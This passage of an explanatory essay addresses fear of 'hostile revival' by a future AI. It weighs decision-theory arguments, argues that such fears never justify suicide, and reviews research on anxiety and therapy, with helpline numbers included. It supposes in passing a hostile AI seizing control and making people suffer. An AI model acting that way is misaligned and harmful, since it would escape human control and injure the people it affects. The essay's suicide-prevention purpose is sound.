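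Giving some pain infinite weight would forbid most car journeys, as would a rule of always avoiding the worst possible outcome. It also requires an exact line between pain that happiness can outweigh and pain that it cannot, and it is hard to believe that pain just over the line could be infinitely worse than pain just under it.

Even someone who accepts the rule has no reason to end their life out of fear of hostile revival, because dying earlier would add no protection and would cause other people great suffering. The s-risk literature instead recommends measures such as safer AI design, better cooperation between AI systems and more stable political institutions.

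### Caution about bad luck

A person can also be cautious without giving suffering any special weight. Risk-averse people care how an outcome compares with the worst that could have happened, as well as about the average. One simple version of this rule squares the chance of doing better than each lower outcome. With the gain $G$ and the loss $T$ as before, start from the worst case, $-T$. There is a 99.9% chance of doing better by $T$, and a 3% chance of doing better still by $G$. Preservation is then worth

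$$-T + 0.999^2\,T + 0.03^2\,G \approx -0.0020\,T + 0.0009\,G.$$

This is negative even if the trap is only as bad as the good life is good, so a risk-averse person could decline preservation without thinking that suffering matters more than happiness.

But someone following the same rule would turn down a free bet with a 3% chance of winning £1 and a 0.1% chance of losing £1, even though they would be 30 times more likely to win than to lose. A gentler curve would avoid that, but nothing determines how gentle it should be. If someone has already set $T$ very high because a trap terrifies them, adding risk aversion may also count the same fear twice and give it more weight than they would endorse.

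### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

Expected value runs into a different problem when the stakes have no limit. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a magical reward of 1,000 trillion happy days. You think there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth. The expected reward is

$$10^{-12} \times 10^{15} = 1{,}000 \text{ happy days},$$

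so expected value tells you to hand over the wallet. If you doubt him more, he can promise more, and it costs him nothing.

Frightening stories about AI can work in the same way. Whenever someone points out that an outcome is improbable, the teller can make it last longer or affect more copies. One natural defence is to trust a claim less as its stakes grow, since anyone can invent a larger number. This works against the mugger, who has no evidence, but less well against hostile revival, because preservation exists and the motives have some precedent. A person therefore can't dismiss the whole subject as a trick, but they can still refuse to give a scenario more weight merely because someone has made it more extreme.

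Another defence is to ignore any chance below some threshold, such as one in a million. Most people do something like this every day. But small risks add up. If a factory releases 100,000 chemicals, each with a separate 1 in 2 million chance of killing someone, each risk falls below the threshold, but together they create about a 5% chance of a death.

Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a large enough prize can make any chance worth taking, however small. In symbols, for any sure benefit $v$ and any probability $\varepsilon > 0$, there is some prize $V$ for which $\varepsilon V > v$. It sounds absurd, but it is surprisingly hard to reject. Suppose you could swap a certain good for a 99% chance of something a thousand times better, and then keep making similar swaps. Each one looks reasonable. After 2,000 of them, your chance of getting anything is

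$$0.99^{2000} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{-9},$$

or about 1 in 540 million. To avoid this result, you have to stop at some point and say that no prize, however large, could justify lowering your chance by another 1%.

Accepting fanaticism still doesn't make clear whether to avoid revival. A hostile future could be enormously bad, but Shaw called the benefit of a benign one "virtually infinite". If both the harm and the benefit are infinite, the expected value of revival is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, and counting only the harm would assume the answer in advance.

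### When the remote effects are unknown

Besides lacking a probability, people may be unable to tell whether an act's long-term effects will be good or bad overall, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. DiGiovanni discusses it as an objection to all attempts to improve the far future, because unpredictable events could stop or even reverse a good influence.

He replies that people might be able to foresee near-term choices that would fix the world in a lasting good or bad state, such as the choice of goals for the first very powerful AI. He adds that people could also leave later generations better placed to deal with dangers those generations will understand better than we do. Both replies concern efforts to change what happens to everyone, so they don't give an individual a way to predict what would become of their own brain or records centuries from now.

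For a private decision, it helps to separate foreseeable effects from unforeseeable ones. Arranging preservation or burial after a natural death has fairly modest foreseeable effects, mainly on money and family. If the remote effects could be good or bad, a person can reasonably decide based on the foreseeable effects and their own temperament, and change their mind later.

A drastic act is different because its known effects are enormous. Suicide would certainly end a life and devastate other people. The only thing to weigh against that is a guess about a distant future, which the death would not make safer. We are clueless about the remote effects of everything, including carrying on as normal, which is why people sensibly decide ordinary matters on the consequences they can see. If fear of these futures has brought thoughts of suicide, you can call or text 988 in the United States, or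 call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, at any hour.

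## Why the argument does not support ending one's life

Some forum posters go beyond refusing preservation. They argue that if hostile revival is possible and would be terrible, a person could avoid it by dying before a hostile AI exists.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. McKenzie thought such futures extremely unlikely and urged readers not to end their lives out of worry about them.

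If you are having thoughts of suicide, for this reason or any other, you can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, at any hour. Find A Helpline lists services in other countries.

### Dying early adds no protection

Someone who lives a full life is as safe from hostile revival as someone who dies early. A person's records remain after death at any age, and an ordinary burial in old age leaves no preserved brain. A longer life does leave more records, but a few more decades of messages would hardly change what an AI could reconstruct.

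One forum reply argued, much as Turchin does about refusal, that a good AI would probably respect what looked like a wish to stay dead. Dying would therefore give up the good outcome without preventing the bad one.

Some posts turn from revival to the fear that a hostile AI could take control within the lifetimes of people now living. Being recoverable has no bearing on this, and everyone alive shares whatever risk there is. An argument must be wrong if it implies that eight billion people should give up their lives over a risk nobody can estimate. One of its errors is to ignore the good futures that living people would also be there to enjoy.

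A plan to wait and act only if AI visibly starts to go wrong is no better, because the person would have to decide on the day of a frightening headline, while still reacting to it. Anyone who has made such a plan should tell a doctor, a helpline or someone they trust now, even if the plan seems to depend on something far off.

### A certain loss against a guess

The losses from a suicide are certain, and they fall on other people too. PAHO's *WHO launches new resources on prevention and decriminalization of suicide* (2023) describes profound and devastating effects on families and entire communities. The posts that make the inference usually leave these effects out because they cover only what might happen to one person.

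One forum commenter argued that the risk of future suffering is completely unknown, with no usable estimate, and that this is enough for the ordinary reasons against suicide to take precedence. Deep uncertainty does not make it helpful to sacrifice things one values.

Ending one's life also rules out every later choice, while evidence about AI is still arriving. Over the next few years people will learn more about how these systems behave and how well developers can control them. They can use what they learn to make the systems safer, so the danger may shrink. Someone who stays alive can take this into account, and may judge the same facts differently once they are less afraid.

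### What other forum users replied

Several replies dealt with the fear before the argument. According to one, the body reacts to the idea of immense suffering as if the threat were present. The heart speeds up, breathing quickens and muscles tense, which might help someone run away but makes it harder to reason carefully about a remote possibility. The advice in that reply was to breathe more slowly, take a break from whatever sets off the anxiety, and notice the physical sensations of anxiety without judging them. The advice in another was to spend a few weeks away from the subject, preferably with some time outdoors, with the assurance that nothing bad would happen in the meantime.

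Others encouraged people to seek company. One user warned that a person who spends a lot of time on scenarios that would justify suicide may, without realising it, be less interested in the scenarios than in the permission they seem to give. The user suggested asking a loved one how one's mood has seemed lately. This is good advice partly because a loved one who knows nothing about AI can still notice that someone has stopped sleeping or answering messages.

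Some people argued that very good futures are far more likely than terrible ones. One of them raised their estimate of the risk considerably during a single conversation, but still said that suicide would be a huge mistake. Others answered one frightening speculation with another, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation whose operators disapprove of suicide. Someone objected that people can invent scenarios to support any conclusion, which is a good reason not to rely on competing scenarios for reassurance.

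The more ordinary reasons for living are stronger. One person was too curious about the future to want to miss it, and hoped to help make it better. Another recommended telling more people about the risks of AI, but stressed that nobody has to devote their life to the problem. A third said that time when life is going fairly well is valuable, and that it would be a pity to spend it dreading something that may never happen.

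None of these reasons depends on a forecast about AI. Someone who expects AI to go badly still has friends, would still leave people grieving, and can still enjoy a meal or get absorbed in their work.

### Why a remote danger can feel close

The argument may still feel convincing after someone has seen why it fails. Research on anxiety and depression helps to explain this. *Towards a model of uncertainty distress in the context of Coronavirus (COVID-19)*, a 2020 paper, sets out an account by the psychologist Paul Salkovskis that can be written as a fraction:

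$$\text{anxiety} \approx \frac{\text{perceived likelihood} \times \text{perceived awfulness}}{\text{perceived ability to cope} + \text{perceived chance of rescue}}.$$

Few researchers have tested the whole formula, but there is good evidence that likelihood and awfulness each matter. The formula suggests why the fear of hostile revival can be so strong. People can imagine the awfulness growing without limit, and a trap is by definition a situation they cannot leave, so the denominator is close to zero. Anxiety can therefore be intense even when the likelihood is tiny, which makes the strength of the fear a poor guide to how likely the danger is.

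Anxiety can also make hostile revival seem more likely. *Anhedonia and Anxious Arousal Are Associated With Distinct Expectations* (2026) describes a theory that anxious people start with a wide range of estimates for how likely a bad event is and rely too much on the top of the range, in order to avoid a catastrophe. Nobody can give a firm upper limit for the chance of hostile revival, so the top of the range can be high. A vivid story may raise it further, because people tend to judge an event as more likely when they can easily picture it.

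Some people also find uncertainty hard to bear. According to *Times Are Harsh, Be Kind to Yourself!* (2022), they see an uncertain situation as threatening even when harm is unlikely. They may want proof that hostile revival is impossible. Nobody can prove that about any imagined danger, so looking for proof can keep the worry going.

*Psychometric properties of the Probability Bias Measure* (2026) reports that people with more severe symptoms of depression or anxiety tend to see bad events as relatively likely and good ones as relatively unlikely. The correlation is often 0.40 or more for depression and 0.30 or more for anxiety. A sceptic might reply that anxious people are more realistic. This has some merit, since most people are too optimistic, but the correlations don't show whose estimates are right.

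Some predictions made by people who are afraid or depressed can be checked. *Evaluating Perceived Probability of Threat-Relevant Outcomes and Temporal Orientation in Flying Phobia* (2016) found that people who were afraid of flying thought bad events on flights were more likely than other people did, although flying is very safe. Coppersmith, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Do people know how suicidal they will be?*, cite an earlier study in which people with depression expected to be much sadder than they turned out to be. They also asked 94 adults with recent suicidal thoughts to predict each night how strong those thoughts would be the next day. For the desire to die, the predictions were too high on 37.3% of days, too low on 27.3% and exactly right on the rest. On average, people expected a slightly stronger desire to die than they felt the next day.

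A frightened or depressed person has good reason not to treat a feeling of certainty as evidence, especially about a future that nobody can check. The argument about AI still has to be judged on its merits, and it fails on them.

### Crises pass

Many suicides happen impulsively in moments of crisis, according to WHO's *Suicide prevention*, and such moments are often short. Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*, followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. Over 42 days, the participants gave 20,255 responses to short phone surveys, some only ten minutes apart. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average.

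When the researchers used only surveys spaced hours apart, they estimated that the most severe periods of wanting to die lasted 9.5 hours. With surveys ten minutes apart, the estimate fell to 1.4 hours. Intent to act tended to fade sooner than the desire to die.

Even in this group, most people answered zero more often than any other number. In the preprint of the study, Coppersmith and colleagues report that this was true of 59 of the 105 participants when asked about desire, and 78 when asked about intent. People varied a lot, and for some the thoughts came back or lasted longer, so waiting for a bad period to pass is only part of the solution. But a person in crisis often needs to get through the next few hours, which doesn't require solving the problem of superintelligence.

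It can help to spend those hours with someone, in person or on the phone, and to ask another person to look after anything in the home that could be dangerous. WHO recommends limiting access to the means of suicide as one of its four main prevention measures. Anyone in immediate danger should call their local emergency number.

Hearing from people who have come through a suicidal crisis may also help. WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2023), a guide for journalists, reports that stories of people overcoming such a crisis can lead to fewer suicides.

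### Treatment helps

Therapy reduces both suicidal thoughts and the risk that someone will act on them. *Suicidal Ideation and Suicide Attempts After Direct or Indirect Psychotherapy* (Cristea, 2025) combined 147 randomised trials with 11,001 participants in total. Some therapies addressed suicidal thinking directly, while others treated another problem, such as depression.

| Focus of the therapy | Reduction in suicidal thoughts (standard deviations) | Reduction in the risk of a suicide attempt |
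|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thinking | 0.39 | 28% |
| Another mental health problem | 0.30 | 32% |

A reduction of 0.39 standard deviations means the average person in therapy had weaker suicidal thoughts than about 65% of people in the comparison groups. The two kinds of therapy had similar effects, so someone who finds it easier to ask for help with anxiety first can still benefit. It is best to tell the therapist about any suicidal thoughts too, so they can help with those directly.

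Therapists can also treat the habit of going over the same fear again and again. *Efficacy of cognitive behavioral therapy in treating repetitive negative thinking* (Stenzel, Keller and colleagues, 2025) combined 55 studies of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change patterns of thought and behaviour that keep a problem going. The studies had 4,970 participants, and on average CBT reduced worry and other repetitive negative thinking by 0.67 standard deviations compared with the control groups. Treatments designed specifically for such thinking reduced it by 0.99 standard deviations, and more general ones by 0.56.

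For some people, unwanted thoughts about a hostile AI may be part of obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD), which a clinician can assess. One common treatment, a form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), helps a person face a feared thought without doing the things that usually relieve it, such as searching for one more reassuring argument. *Effectiveness and acceptability of cognitive–behavioural therapy delivery formats for obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Wang, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of delivering CBT in 61 trials with 3,710 patients. Every format worked better than the control conditions. Therapy by phone or video did about as well as meeting in person, and even self-help without a therapist had a moderate effect. Most of the trials had a high risk of bias, but the more reliable ones alone gave broadly similar results.

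The measured benefit of CBT depends partly on what it is compared with. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults* (2025), which covers 375 trials and 32,968 patients, found large effects compared with being on a waiting list and more modest effects compared with usual care. It still concluded that CBT is probably effective for depression, anxiety disorders and OCD. People who aren't helped by the first treatment can try others. *Efficacy of psychotherapies for mental disorders* (Cuijpers, 2026), which draws on more than 1,000 trials, found no evidence that CBT is better than other therapies for most disorders.

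These trials did not focus on people who feared a future AI. But Stenzel and colleagues cite studies suggesting that the repetition of thoughts matters more than their content, so treatment has a good chance of helping with this fear too. At a first appointment, a person can start by saying that a frightening thought keeps coming back and sometimes makes them think about suicide, without having to explain acausal threats.
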